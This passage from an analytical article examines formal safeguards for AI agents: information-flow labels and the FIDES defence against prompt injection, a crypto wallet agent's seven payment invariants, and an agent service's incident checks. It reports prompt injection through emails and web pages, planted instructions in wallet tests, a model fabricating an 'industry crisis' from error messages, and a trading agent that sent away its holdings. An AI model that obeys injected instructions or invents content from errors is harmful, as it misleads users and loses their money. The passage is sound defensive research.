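□(pending = ∅ ∨ t ≤ 60).

If Bob is still in the set after 61 seconds, the log shows a violation.

Doshi and colleagues set the limit in steps instead of seconds. The emails must come directly after the update, so if there are three attendees, the next three tool calls must be emails to them. A monitor can report a violation as soon as the agent makes any other call. But if the agent updates the event and then stops, there is no other call to detect, so the monitor also needs a clock or a signal that marks the end of the run.

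### Labels on data and tools

Information flow control attaches labels to data, works out the labels of anything derived from that data, and checks them before the data is sent anywhere. Doshi and colleagues want each tool to declare at least three labels: what the tool can do (such as read or write), how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. A program could then stop data labeled "private" from reaching a tool that writes to the outside world. If a tool cannot determine whether something is personal information, the program could ask the user.

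A more precise kind of label is the set of people who may read a piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use such labels in a system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the intersection of their reader sets. If the appointment has the label {user} and the meeting has the label {user, Bob}, an email based on both gets

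{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}.

Every recipient must be in the reader set. Bob isn't, so the email cannot go to him. Trust labels work similarly, in that anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

Language models make labels hard to propagate precisely, because any text a model has read could influence anything it writes. The cautious approach is to give each output the combined labels of everything in the model's context. After the agent has listed the calendar, all its output has the label {user}. This includes the email "Our meeting has moved to 3 p.m.", since the agent chose that time after reading about the appointment. Read strictly, the privacy specification forbids the email that the notification specification requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking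 becomes pointless.

One solution is declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label. The system could treat the user's agreement to 3 p.m. as permission to tell Bob the new time, but nothing else. Another solution is to limit how much information can get out. Costa and colleagues' labels can also record whether a value is a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a fixed list, or free text, and a policy can restrict the first two less. A working day from 9 to 5 has 16 half-hour slots, so the choice of a slot reveals at most four bits, which may hint at when the user is busy but can't state a diagnosis.

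### Four tiers of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues sort actions into four tiers. A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call and enforce the tiers, so enforcement would not depend on the model's behavior.

| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuse the action | Putting private data into an email |
| Mustlist | Require the action | Emailing each attendee after an update |
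| Allowlist | Permit it without asking | Sending each attendee a first notification after an update |
| Confirmation | Ask the user | Sending an email that may include private information |

An email with private data fits both the blocklist and the confirmation tier, so developers have to decide which tier takes priority. The email in the allowlist example doesn't need a check for necessity, but its content still has to pass the privacy check.

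Doshi and colleagues also suggest stricter and looser policies. The strictest blocks all email after the agent has listed the calendar. This prevents the leak but violates the mustlist, because the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash and could then never notify anyone. A looser policy asks for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. This would not have prevented the leak, because the email went to colleagues.

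The meaning of a user's confirmation also depends on what the user was asked. The user in the example agreed only to a new time for the meeting. A useful prompt would show the email's text and recipients. Prompts would also have to be rare, since people who see too many start approving them without reading.

### Secrecy compares several runs

Suppose Bob receives the email "Our meeting has moved to 3 p.m." We cannot tell from this run alone whether he has learned anything private. If the agent would have chosen 3 p.m. whatever the appointment was, the new time tells him nothing about it. But if the agent chooses 3 p.m. for medical appointments and 4 p.m. for all others, and Bob knows this, he can infer that the appointment is medical.

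The formal requirement is noninterference, which means that private data has no effect on what an outsider observes. In one version, for every two runs t and t′ of the system,

if t and t′ start out the same for Bob, they look the same to Bob throughout.

Whether one trace is acceptable under this requirement depends on which others the system can produce. The requirement is therefore not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, which would sort individual traces into allowed and forbidden ones. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty, meaning a set of allowed systems, where each system is a set of traces. "Attendees hear within a minute, on average over all runs" is another example, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

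Removing some of a system's runs can break a hyperproperty, although it cannot break an invariant that every run satisfies. Suppose an agent picks 3 p.m. or 4 p.m. at random, whatever the appointment is, so the possible times reveal nothing about it. If a developer removes the runs with "medical, 4 p.m." and "other, 3 p.m.", the time reveals whether the appointment is medical, even though the agent does nothing that it could not do before.

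Some hyperproperties can still be restated as invariants. A violation of the two-run condition above is a pair of finite runs, so an engineer can model two copies of the system side by side and prove an ordinary invariant about the pair. Language models complicate this because their outputs are partly random, so two runs may differ even when the private data is the same. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for agents, therefore states its secrecy guarantee in terms of probabilities.

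A runtime monitor has a harder problem because it observes only one run. According to Volpano (1999), no monitor for secrecy can be both sound and complete, so it must either miss some leaks or block some harmless runs.

Monitors designed to catch every leak enforce a stricter condition on each run. Russo and Sabelfeld's *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* illustrates the problem with the program "if secret then public := 1". The program never copies the secret, but anyone who sees the public variable change learns something about the secret. A monitor can prevent this by enforcing the invariant that the program must not write to a public variable while it is in a branch that depends on a secret. If the programmer fixes in advance which variables are secret, this rule and a ban on direct copying are enough for noninterference, apart from what an observer can learn from whether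 the program finishes. However, the monitor also blocks "if secret then public := 1 else public := 1", which reveals nothing.

For an agent, the same rule becomes "no email to Bob after reading a private event", because the model chooses every action after reading its whole context, so everything it does after seeing a private event depends on a secret. This is close to the strictest blocklist above, and Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. FIDES instead guarantees explicit secrecy. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, proposed this property as an account of what label tracking enforces. Private data must not flow into an email to Bob, even through several steps, but the agent's choice of actions may still depend on that data. An agent that sends Bob a harmless greeting only when the appointment is medical would satisfy explicit secrecy and still leak. So label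 tracking in practice blocks some harmless emails and permits some leaks.

### The Alloy check

Doshi and colleagues tested their design on a model written in Alloy, a language based on relational logic. The model contains the steps of a run, the tools, and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The condition *private_leak* is true if private data reaches a tool that should not receive it. The safeguards are steps, such as user confirmation or declassification, that must occur at particular points in the run.

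Alloy's analyser then checked every trace up to a size limit. It quickly found violations without the policies, such as private data in an email to an outsider, but none with them. It also confirmed that useful runs were still possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without a leak. This rules out the trivial solution of blocking everything, much as the permissiveness requirement did for the airfield robot.

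The researchers conclude that violations cannot occur with these tools, but their bounded search rules out violations only up to its bound, which they do not report. Alloy users often argue that most design errors show up in small examples. That argument is reasonable for three tools, but it does not prove that no violation exists beyond the bound.

Checking a larger bound would not show whether the model matches a real agent. The model treats every label as correct, so if a tool mislabels the appointment as "public", *private_leak* stays false even though the email goes out. The model also counts a confirmation as a safeguard even if the user clicks "yes" without reading. The result applies only to a design, because Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the policy engine that would intercept the calls.

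### Who supplies the labels

Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers can add a few optional hints describing what a tool does, but the standard advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but an outside developer could falsely label a tool's output "trusted" and its outgoing messages "read-only". For outside tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using approved vendors or certifying the labels, and perhaps eventually checking the labels against the tool's code.

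Labels assigned in good faith can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but the sender may have shared it more widely. The same method would work for calendar events, using their attendees, but it would fail if the user had pasted a private note into the description of a meeting with Bob, because Bob would be in that event's reader set.

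By default, FIDES labels the user's messages as trusted and public. In the calendar example, the conversation opens with a notice that includes the title of the new appointment. If a developer passes this notice to the agent as a user message and keeps the default labels, the title is treated as public and no later check will stop it from leaking.

### What a working defence costs

Costa and colleagues built FIDES mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. When a tool returns data that would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, or have a separate model with no tools summarise them into a new variable. If the main model needs to read the data, it can, but its context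 then takes on the stricter label. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy.

They tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated workplaces. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against either agent. (AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that they were not real.) The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

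| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovers many of the task completions lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, but FIDES still completes only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of these failures are intended. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behavior a prompt injection exploits. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so today's models would probably lose fewer tasks. In *SPA* (2026), however, turning on information flow control still cut one agent's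 completion rate from 53% to 29%. That agent wrote its plan first and was already hard to attack, so the success rate of attacks fell only from 0.4% to zero.

The perfect security score also depends on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair way to test the enforcement, but real developers do not know in advance where attacks will come from.

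*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, argues that comparing completion rates may make the defence look worse than it is. An agent without labels has to ask the user before every consequential action. With o3-mini, such an agent needed about 48 confirmations over the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32 and FIDES to 19, with similar completion rates. An agent that was also told the rules, so that it could plan around them, completed 59% of tasks without any confirmation, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent without labels. These counts assume that users would approve the actions in every successful run.

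None of these tests measures accidental leaks like the one in the calendar, and the policies might not prevent them. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues permit a call if either every recipient may read the data or the agent has read only trusted content. They reason that without an attacker's text in the context, any disclosure is probably what the user wanted. If the calendar agent has read only events that the user wrote, its context is trusted, so the policy allows the email to Bob. To stop it, the check on recipients has to apply to every email unless the user gives permission.

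## A wallet agent: seven invariants for irreversible payments

A payment on a public ledger such as Bitcoin or Ethereum is hard to take back because no bank can reverse it. Cryptitalk-wallet is an AI agent that makes such payments. The user types a request, and a language model turns it into a transaction that specifies the paying wallet, ledger, destination address, service and amount. The software shows the transaction to the user and, after they confirm it, signs it with a secret key and broadcasts it to the network. Users can also install avatars, agents that send requests to the wallet while the user is away, for example to buy some bitcoin every day.

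In August 2026 the wallet's developer published seven invariants for this system, with a proof that together they guarantee a condition called execution fidelity.

### Nothing, or exactly what the user saw

A session σ consists of a request, the transaction τ_p that the wallet shows as a preview, and whatever the wallet then does. Let real(σ) be the collection of transactions that take effect on the ledger as a result. Execution fidelity is the condition

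real(σ) ∈ {∅, {τ_p}}.

Either nothing happens, or the previewed transaction happens once. This requires real(σ) to be a multiset, a collection that counts repeats. If the wallet makes the same payment twice, the multiset is {τ_p, τ_p}, which violates the definition. An ordinary set would still be {τ_p}, so the double payment would satisfy the definition.

A wallet that never pays anybody satisfies fidelity, because fidelity is a safety property and not a liveness property. A wallet that misunderstands its user can satisfy it too. If somebody asks to send 1 unit, the preview shows 10, and the user confirms without noticing, then a single payment of 10 satisfies fidelity. The developer deliberately left out the user's intent because no program can decide in general whether a transaction is a faithful reading of a sentence. The goal is to make a misreading the only thing that can still go wrong,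 so that the user has only the small preview to check.

The proof allows for six kinds of fault:

- **F1:** The model picks the wrong transaction, which could be any transaction at all.
- **F2:** The ledger changes between planning and broadcast, for example because the money has gone.
- **F3:** After the broadcast, the wallet cannot tell whether the transaction took effect, or receives wrong information about it.
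- **F4:** The model calls a tool again, any number of times, especially after an error.
- **F5:** A request from outside arrives more than once.
- **F6:** The caller is an avatar and not the user.

### Deriving the seven invariants

If a session violates fidelity, the ledger contains either a transaction other than τ_p or more than one copy of τ_p. The developer divides the first case into transactions that nobody saw and altered versions of the one the user saw, then works out what the software must check to exclude each.

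Moving money requires the signing key, so Invariant 1, the confirm gate, forbids the wallet to derive the key until it receives confirmation of the transaction it showed. The caller who confirms might not be entitled to do so, so Invariant 5 also requires every call to carry a set of permissions Σ. The wallet accepts a call only if Σ includes all the permissions the transaction needs, Σ_τ (that is, Σ_τ ⊆ Σ). For example, an avatar that may only transfer money cannot exchange currencies, even if a malicious web page causes it to try.

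Software meant to be helpful can alter a payment. Suppose the user confirms a payment of 200, but the wallet holds only 180 by the time it broadcasts. A program that sends 180 instead has made a payment the user never confirmed. Invariant 2 requires the wallet to check the balance before signing and to refuse if it is too low. The wallet must read the balance directly from the ledger, because faster indexing services may be out of date.

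A payment can be repeated for several reasons, and preventing one doesn't prevent the others. The wallet can cause a repeat by reporting failure when a payment went through. After broadcasting a transaction, the wallet searches for it for up to 12 seconds. If it finds nothing, Invariant 3 requires it to report "uncertain" instead of "failed", and Invariant 4 forbids it to claim success. An avatar might still try again, so Invariant 6 forbids it to repeat a payment until it has checked the ledger and confirmed that the earlier attempt had no effect. The network can also deliver one request twice. Under Invariant 7, if the receiving server gets an identical request from the same sender within 30 seconds, it resends its earlier response and does nothing else.

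The wallet's payment tool enforces Invariants 1 to 4. The layer that authenticates callers enforces Invariant 5 before any tool runs, the avatar's program enforces Invariant 6, and the web server enforces Invariant 7. A wallet with one human user, no avatars and no outside requests needs only the first four. Invariant 5 becomes necessary when software can call the wallet, Invariant 6 when an agent can retry without a person, and Invariant 7 when requests arrive over a network. Because the invariants are derived from failure modes, a developer who adds one of these features can see which check it requires.

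### The proof, and a payment still on its way

The proof goes through the same cases:

1. Every payment needs a signature, and every signature needs the key. The wallet derives the key only for a confirmed preview, and a session has only one preview. So nothing except τ_p can take effect.
2. A second copy of τ_p would need a retry or a repeated delivery. The wallet does not report a false failure, the avatar does not retry a payment that it finds on the ledger, and the server absorbs repeated deliveries.
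3. If the balance has become too low, the wallet refuses, so it never sends an altered amount.

The developer assumes that the wallet's code is correct and nothing can bypass its checks, that nobody has stolen the keys, that the ledger's recent history does not change, and that the servers the wallet uses to read the ledger do not falsify its data.

Step 2 has a gap even under these assumptions, because a transaction can wait in the network before the ledger records it. If the avatar checks during the wait, finds nothing and pays again, both payments may go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that more checking cannot solve this. Until a slow request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task after a loss must eventually retry, so if the delay is long enough, it also retries while the first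 request is still on its way.

An agent that knew the longest possible delay could avoid this by waiting, but fault F3 allows the outcome to stay hidden for any length of time. The theorem holds only if "no effect" in Invariant 6 means that the payment can never appear on the ledger, not just that it isn't there now. Looking at the ledger is not enough to establish that a payment can never appear.

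The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to every attempt at the same action so that the service performs it only once. Ethereum has a similar safeguard built in. Each account numbers its transactions and the ledger accepts only one per number, so a retry that reuses the number can replace the original transaction but can't create a second one. None of the seven invariants requires a safeguard of this kind.

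Li measured the difference in a simulation with six services, including billing, email and software deployment. When the service had acted but its reply got lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in flight, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the window in which duplicates can occur without keys as small. The two findings are compatible, because Li created the delay deliberately and did not measure how often such delays occur in practice.

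Waiting worked well if the delay was short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right. Under the same delays, using software to attach keys to every action automatically got 94% right, and a run took a minute and a half on average.

A wallet agent can also prevent duplicate payments without being able to find out whether a payment went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted agents' actions partway through and then replayed them. With a full set of safeguards, none of 200 actions happened twice, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler set-ups. When Xu switched off only the step that looks up the true outcome, there were still no duplicates, but the agent could not tell what had happened in any of 100 crashes. A wallet in that state will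 not pay the rent twice, but its user won't know whether it has been paid.

### 400 instead of 200

On 30 April 2026, an avatar was making its daily bitcoin purchase for 200 USDT, a token that tracks the US dollar. The wallet reported that the purchase had failed, and the avatar tried again. Both purchases went through on Ethereum, three minutes apart, so the user spent 400 USDT.

The developer had already changed the wallet after an earlier near miss of this kind. The change did not help because the avatar, a separate program, treated the wallet's first response as final. Invariant 6 dates from this incident, and the developer added the check to the avatar within the week. The check would have prevented the second purchase if the first was already on the ledger when the avatar read it.

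### "False" read as true

The payment tool returns a preview when its *confirm* setting is false and releases the key when it is true. Some programs that connect to the wallet send this setting as text, so the wallet received the word "false" instead of the logical value. Because the wallet uses Python, which counts any non-empty text as true, it treated unconfirmed calls as confirmed and could sign transactions that nobody had approved.

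Invariant 1 was correct, but the code did not implement it. The proof assumes correct code, so it does not protect against this failure. The developer advises reading the theorem in reverse. If the wallet does something that fidelity forbids, and the assumptions about keys and ledgers hold, then the running software must violate some invariant. This narrows the search for the bug, but certifying the code would require a machine-checked proof about the program itself.

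The developer's published pseudocode has the same kind of weakness. It recomputes the transaction on every call and checks only whether *confirm* is true, not whether the wallet has already shown that transaction to anybody. If the deployed wallet works the same way, a model that sets *confirm* to true on its first call will skip the preview, and fault F4 allows the model to make any call.

### Nine kinds of failure

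The developer recorded nine kinds of failure while building and running the system, and matched each to an invariant. The last column below gives the effect on the ledger if the invariant is missing, and is not from the developer.

| Failure | Invariant | Effect on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet reports a payment that never reached the network | 4 | None |
| Payment goes through, but the wallet stops looking too soon and reports failure | 3 | A retry can add a second payment |
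| Wallet reads the text "false" as true | 1 | Unapproved payment |
| Agent picks a wallet with no money in it | 2 | None |
| No service can move the funds between two ledgers | None | None |
| Wallet relies on an out-of-date balance | 2 | None, unless the software adjusts the amount |
| Agent repeats an old conclusion that a payment is impossible | 6 | None |
| Exchange carries out half of an operation that it describes as all-or-nothing | 2 | Half the operation |
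| The same request arrives twice | 7 | Possibly two payments |

The developer fixed the bugs and wrote down the seven invariants before deriving the same seven from the definition of fidelity. The developer presents the match as a check on the derivation, since every failure but one fits one of its cases and none needed an eighth invariant. The exception is the missing service between two ledgers. It is a liveness failure, in which the user cannot do something they want to do, and a safety condition does not cover such failures.

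This agreement is weak evidence, because someone who has just fixed nine bugs will probably remember them when deciding what each case of the derivation requires. The fit is also looser than the developer suggests. In three other rows of the table, nothing reaches the ledger, so those failures satisfy fidelity just as the missing service does. Invariant 4 is a sensible rule against misleading the user with a false "Sent", but the definition of fidelity concerns only the ledger. An agent that wrongly believes a payment is impossible has made no duplicate for Invariant 6 to prevent.

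A better test would use failures that the developer had not seen, such as Li's delayed request. It falls under "something repeated", one of the derivation's categories, which together cover every logical possibility. But Invariants 3, 4, 6 and 7 do not exclude it. A derivation can guarantee that its categories are complete, but the list of causes within each category still depends on what the analyst thinks of.

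### Why the benefit depends on the model

The developer also tested the wallet on 60 prompts designed to provoke every kind of failure except repeated delivery, which had a separate test. For comparison, the same models were given the same payment tools without the preview, the balance check or the check after the broadcast. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model responded correctly.

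| Model | With the checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7 | 10.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 86.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0 | 56.7 |

The checks appear to add more than 70 percentage points for two of the models and about 3 for Gemini. Without any checks, Gemini declined to call a payment tool on 46 of the 60 prompts, which left few bad payments to stop. Had the developer tested only Claude, the checks would have looked indispensable, and had the developer tested only Gemini, they would have looked useless. (A fourth model, GPT-5 nano, was so slow that it has results with the checks for only about 20 prompts.)

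The large gains are also partly due to the scoring. When the right response was not to pay, a preview counted as a success. The wallet is programmed to answer an unconfirmed payment call with a preview, so it scored well in these cases. The test did not measure whether a user would have noticed that the previewed transaction was wrong.

In the comparison condition, each model had only one turn. The developer recorded whether it tried to call a payment tool, but did not run the tool or let the model continue. The test therefore could not have revealed a failure like the double payment, which began with the avatar's response to an error. So Gemini's cautious behavior on this test does not justify running the model without the checks.

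The results of removing one invariant at a time are hard to interpret. Without Invariant 2 or 4, scores changed by less than 4 points, and Claude's rose slightly. One reason is that the models could look up balances with another tool and refuse on their own. For the other five invariants, the developer wrote small test programs that imitate the wallet's code. Switching off Invariant 1, 3 or 5 reduced the score from 20 out of 20 to between 5 and 8, and switching off Invariant 6 or 7 reduced it to zero. These tests confirm that each of the five checks blocks the failure it was written for, but only on inputs the developer chose.

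Nobody else can recompute these figures because the developer has not released the prompts or the results. The developer cites wallet privacy as the reason, but acknowledges that the experiment used only test wallets and that its data could be published separately.

The wallet has also carried out 108 real operations on eight ledgers, mostly trades and transfers between ledgers. The developer does not offer these as evidence that the invariants work, because there is no comparison group. The record for the avatar that buys bitcoin gives some idea of how often the checks interrupt a purchase. Of 87 runs, 28 succeeded, 28 ended with a referral to the user, 21 with an error and 10 with a safety stop. None produced a duplicate, which is compatible with a true duplicate rate of up to about 4%. Some of the stops were probably right, for instance if the account was short of money, so we can't tell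 how many good purchases the checks prevented.

Li tested newer systems with a different set of checks and also found that the effect depended on the model. A software layer that looked before retrying, and attached keys where the service accepted them, raised the success rate of a weaker Microsoft model from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%, because it already looked before retrying and the layer could not detect its remaining failures either. The layer made one OpenAI model perform worse. Its messages stated that every retry would be verified, and the model then asked a human for help less often. When requests were delayed, the model's duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The effect of putting keys on every action depended much less on the model, because keys change how the service handles a repeated request.

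A guard may also add little protection against hidden malicious instructions when the model is capable. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a guard that checks a wallet agent's transactions with a logic solver. In 20 trial runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, most of the planted instructions failed because the agent ignored or declined them. Haiku tried to follow two, one of which would have transferred ownership of a contract, but a filter in the software running the agent blocked both. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have affected how careful they were.

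### What the user still has to check

With the other faults excluded, the only remaining risk is that the previewed transaction isn't what the user meant. The developer believes a person can judge this in a fraction of a second.

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 wallet users about what they look at before signing. 78% said they looked at the amount and 71% at the recipient's address. Few checked which ledger the transaction was on, although a payment on the wrong ledger can be just as wrong as one to the wrong address. In a second study of 30 participants, 40% agreed to sign a phishing request and only 47% agreed to sign a harmless login, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Looking at the address may not be enough either, because wallets abbreviate addresses, users often compare only the beginning and the end, and attackers generate addresses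 that match at both ends (*There Will Be Spam*, 2026).

Frequent requests make people less careful still. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that it sells, and approving a command in a test environment is different from spending one's own money. According to the same report, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may give an occasional preview of a whole payment the same attention they give a plan.

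The wording of the preview also matters. Qin and Duan built a tool that explains each request in plain language and marks risky ones in colour. In a test with 128 people, those who used it were better at identifying risky requests and found the task less demanding.

### When nobody is watching

An avatar acts while its user is away, so nobody compares the preview with the request. The wallet checks only that the avatar has permission to make that type of transaction. If an avatar with permission to transfer money turns "send one unit" into a transfer of ten, the wallet will send ten, and all seven invariants will still hold.

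Something like this happened in February 2026 to Lobstar Wilde, an unattended trading agent unrelated to cryptitalk-wallet. A stranger on social media asked it for a small donation, and it sent all it held of one token. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000 and says the agent misread the request. Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) describes a software error that multiplied the intended amount by 1,000, and values the tokens at about $250,000 at the time. On either account, permission to transfer tokens would have allowed the payment.

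The developer's preferred extension is to let permissions limit the content of a transaction, with spending caps, lists of approved recipients and limits on how often an avatar may pay. A cap is an ordinary invariant, such as

□(sent today ≤ 250 USDT).

If the wallet counts every payment it has broadcast, including those with an uncertain outcome, this condition would also have stopped the second purchase on 30 April, even if the outcome of the first was still unknown. Fortune (2026) describes a similar check for shopping agents, in which the retailer compares each purchase with a signed record of what the user authorised. A cap does not stop a wrong payment that falls within it, but it limits the loss.

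### The 30-second window and unfinished plans

Under invariant 7, the server recognises a repeated request only for 30 seconds. The developer added this check on 1 May 2026, the day after the double payment. That day, an outside service sent the avatar an instruction, received an error message although the instruction had arrived, and sent it again eight seconds later. The 30-second window is long enough to catch that repeat, but if it had come after a minute, the server would have treated it as a new request. The theorem covers only one session at a time, so it would permit both payments.

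The payments company Stripe keeps its keys for at least 24 hours, according to its *Idempotent requests*. The wallet could not copy that figure, because it recognises repeats by comparing the sender and the exact content. With a 24-hour window, it would ignore the second request from a user who wanted to make the same payment twice in a day. Stripe's customers choose a key for each payment, so two deliberate payments have different keys even if they are otherwise identical.

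The theorem also covers only one transaction at a time. Suppose an avatar plans to exchange USDT for ether and then move the ether to another ledger. If the exchange goes through and the move fails, both steps satisfy fidelity, since one happened exactly as previewed and the other did not happen. But the user is left with ether on the wrong ledger, and changing it back to USDT takes another transaction at the current price. For a whole plan, it follows at most that the completed steps are the first few in the right order, with no repeats. The developer regards a guarantee for whole plans as the most important open problem.

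## A running agent service: standing checks written after incidents

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) draws on 22 incident reports, compared with the nine failures the wallet's developer worked from. The reports come from a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026. The assistant uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects language models to messaging apps. About 40 scheduled jobs collect new research papers, look for links among stored notes and send the results to the user. Wu is the only human operator. The AI model Claude helped write the software and the incident reports, and drafted the paper.

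### What makes a failure silent

The incidents date from 9 April to 2 June 2026. To qualify, a failure had to reach the live system, continue for some time while every automatic indicator looked normal, and end in a complete report. Obvious crashes did not count, but failures that produced useless alerts did. For example, the evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A backup model provider's free quota had run out, but that information was lost as the error passed through three programs.

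Before fixing anything, the operator and Claude trace the causes from the first event to what the user saw. They look for a trigger (the event that starts the failure), an amplifier (the design flaw that spreads it) and a concealer (whatever keeps people from noticing it). Wu argues that a repair should deal with the amplifier or the concealer, since the possible triggers are endless.

The first version of the catalogue sorted incidents by the job that failed. The same mechanisms kept turning up in unrelated jobs, so the final version sorts them by mechanism:

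| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | 1 | A text tool on the Mac stopped at a malformed character, which kept the monitoring script down for seven days |
| Wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost error | 5 | The "502" message |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into industry news |
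| Missed step or blind diagnosis | 8 | macOS blocked a backup for 60 days, and also blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looked normal |

Nobody outside the project checked the classification.

### Two incidents and their checks

In April, the service gained a new job that was meant to write an in-depth analysis every evening. The registry, a file listing the jobs that should run, marked it as enabled, but nobody had added it to the crontab, the timetable that determines what the Mac runs. Wu (2026) reports in a blog post that the job missed two evenings before the user noticed. Several small bugs helped hide the omission, including a pre-launch check that searched for only one of two possible warnings.

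This incident belongs to the "missed step" class. The condition that excludes it is

□(enabled ⊆ scheduled),

which means that every job enabled in the registry is also in the crontab. To check it, a program reads the registry, asks the Mac for its crontab, and reports any job it cannot find. During the first week it found all 36 jobs. The operator then allowed the program to add missing jobs by itself, and it kept creating a duplicate entry. After that, the service got a new rule that an audit may report a problem but may not change anything.

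As published, this check tests only whether the crontab has a line containing the job's identifier, so it would pass a job scheduled for the wrong hour. Wu's *Why Enterprise AI Needs Ontology Before It Needs More Models* describes this fault in the same service, where a job meant to run at 08:00 and 20:00 was still running every three hours. The check would also pass if a job appeared twice, so it could not have caught the duplicates.

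In the second incident, a language model fabricated an analysis from error messages. A nightly job uses the model to look for links among about 290 notes. One night a malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned an error. The script wrote its error messages to the same output channel as its results, so the next step received lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of findings. The model was required to find a common theme in them, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The service sent this to the user as a routine digest.

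The most important repair was a three-character code change that redirected the script's error messages to a separate channel. This became a rule for all scripts, and a program now scans them for violations. But the scan examines only the scripts, so it can't guarantee the condition that matters, □(no error text among the model's source material). If a website returned a page saying "service unavailable" with a normal success code, a script could store the page as content without breaking the rule. The service therefore also labels each source by credibility, removes system alerts from the chat history, and tells its models not to invent facts.

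Both checks belong to an audit that runs once a day and whenever the code changes, so a violation can last for hours before anything reports it. For some conditions, the service uses a runtime monitor instead. The agent once saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that OpenClaw reserves. If that file contains any text, the model is instructed to reply with a short code word when nothing needs attention. The software removes this word from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours every reply reached the user empty. The service now intercepts the model's attempts to write to reserved files, so the violation can't occur by that route.

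### Invariants, checks and meta-rules

By 11 June the service had 90 invariants, 827 checks and 23 meta-rules. Each invariant is a statement in words, with a severity and an average of about nine checks. For example, one invariant is that the service offers the model at most 12 tools. For weeks it had offered 18, because the filtering code never read the settings file that contained the limit. The published check runs the filter and asserts that the number of tools in the resulting list does not exceed the limit in the settings. If somebody raised that limit to 18, the check would still pass, although the invariant would be false.

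The software that runs the checks is available separately as *openclaw-ontology-engine*. It has five types of check, including one that looks for certain text in a file and one that runs a short Python program to test whether a condition is true. Many of these checks show only that some code exists. On 8 April every invariant passed, yet some notifications had not arrived for three days because the scheduled jobs were not loading the user's phone number. A critical invariant must therefore have checks on at least two of three levels: the code or settings, the running environment, and the final effect.

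That requirement is a meta-rule, a rule about all invariants, all jobs or all scripts. Other examples are "Every declaration must have enforcement code" and "Silent failure is a bug". A meta-rule can reveal gaps in parts of the system that have not failed yet. One early scan compared the registry with the invariants and found 26 enabled jobs that no invariant covered. Another found 51 places where a script sent a message and discarded any error.

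The scan for uncovered jobs is easy to get around, because it counts a job as covered if the name of the job's script appears in the code of any check, however trivial the check. The 23 meta-rules also had only 14 scanning programs, so some rules still depended largely on people remembering them.

Wu thinks scanning determines whether a lesson lasts. Two days after the operator fixed a missing import statement in one script, an automated tool put the same mistake into eight others. By 11 June, no failure had recurred under any meta-rule with a scanner, but the oldest scanners were only about two months old.

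### Whether the checks caught anything new

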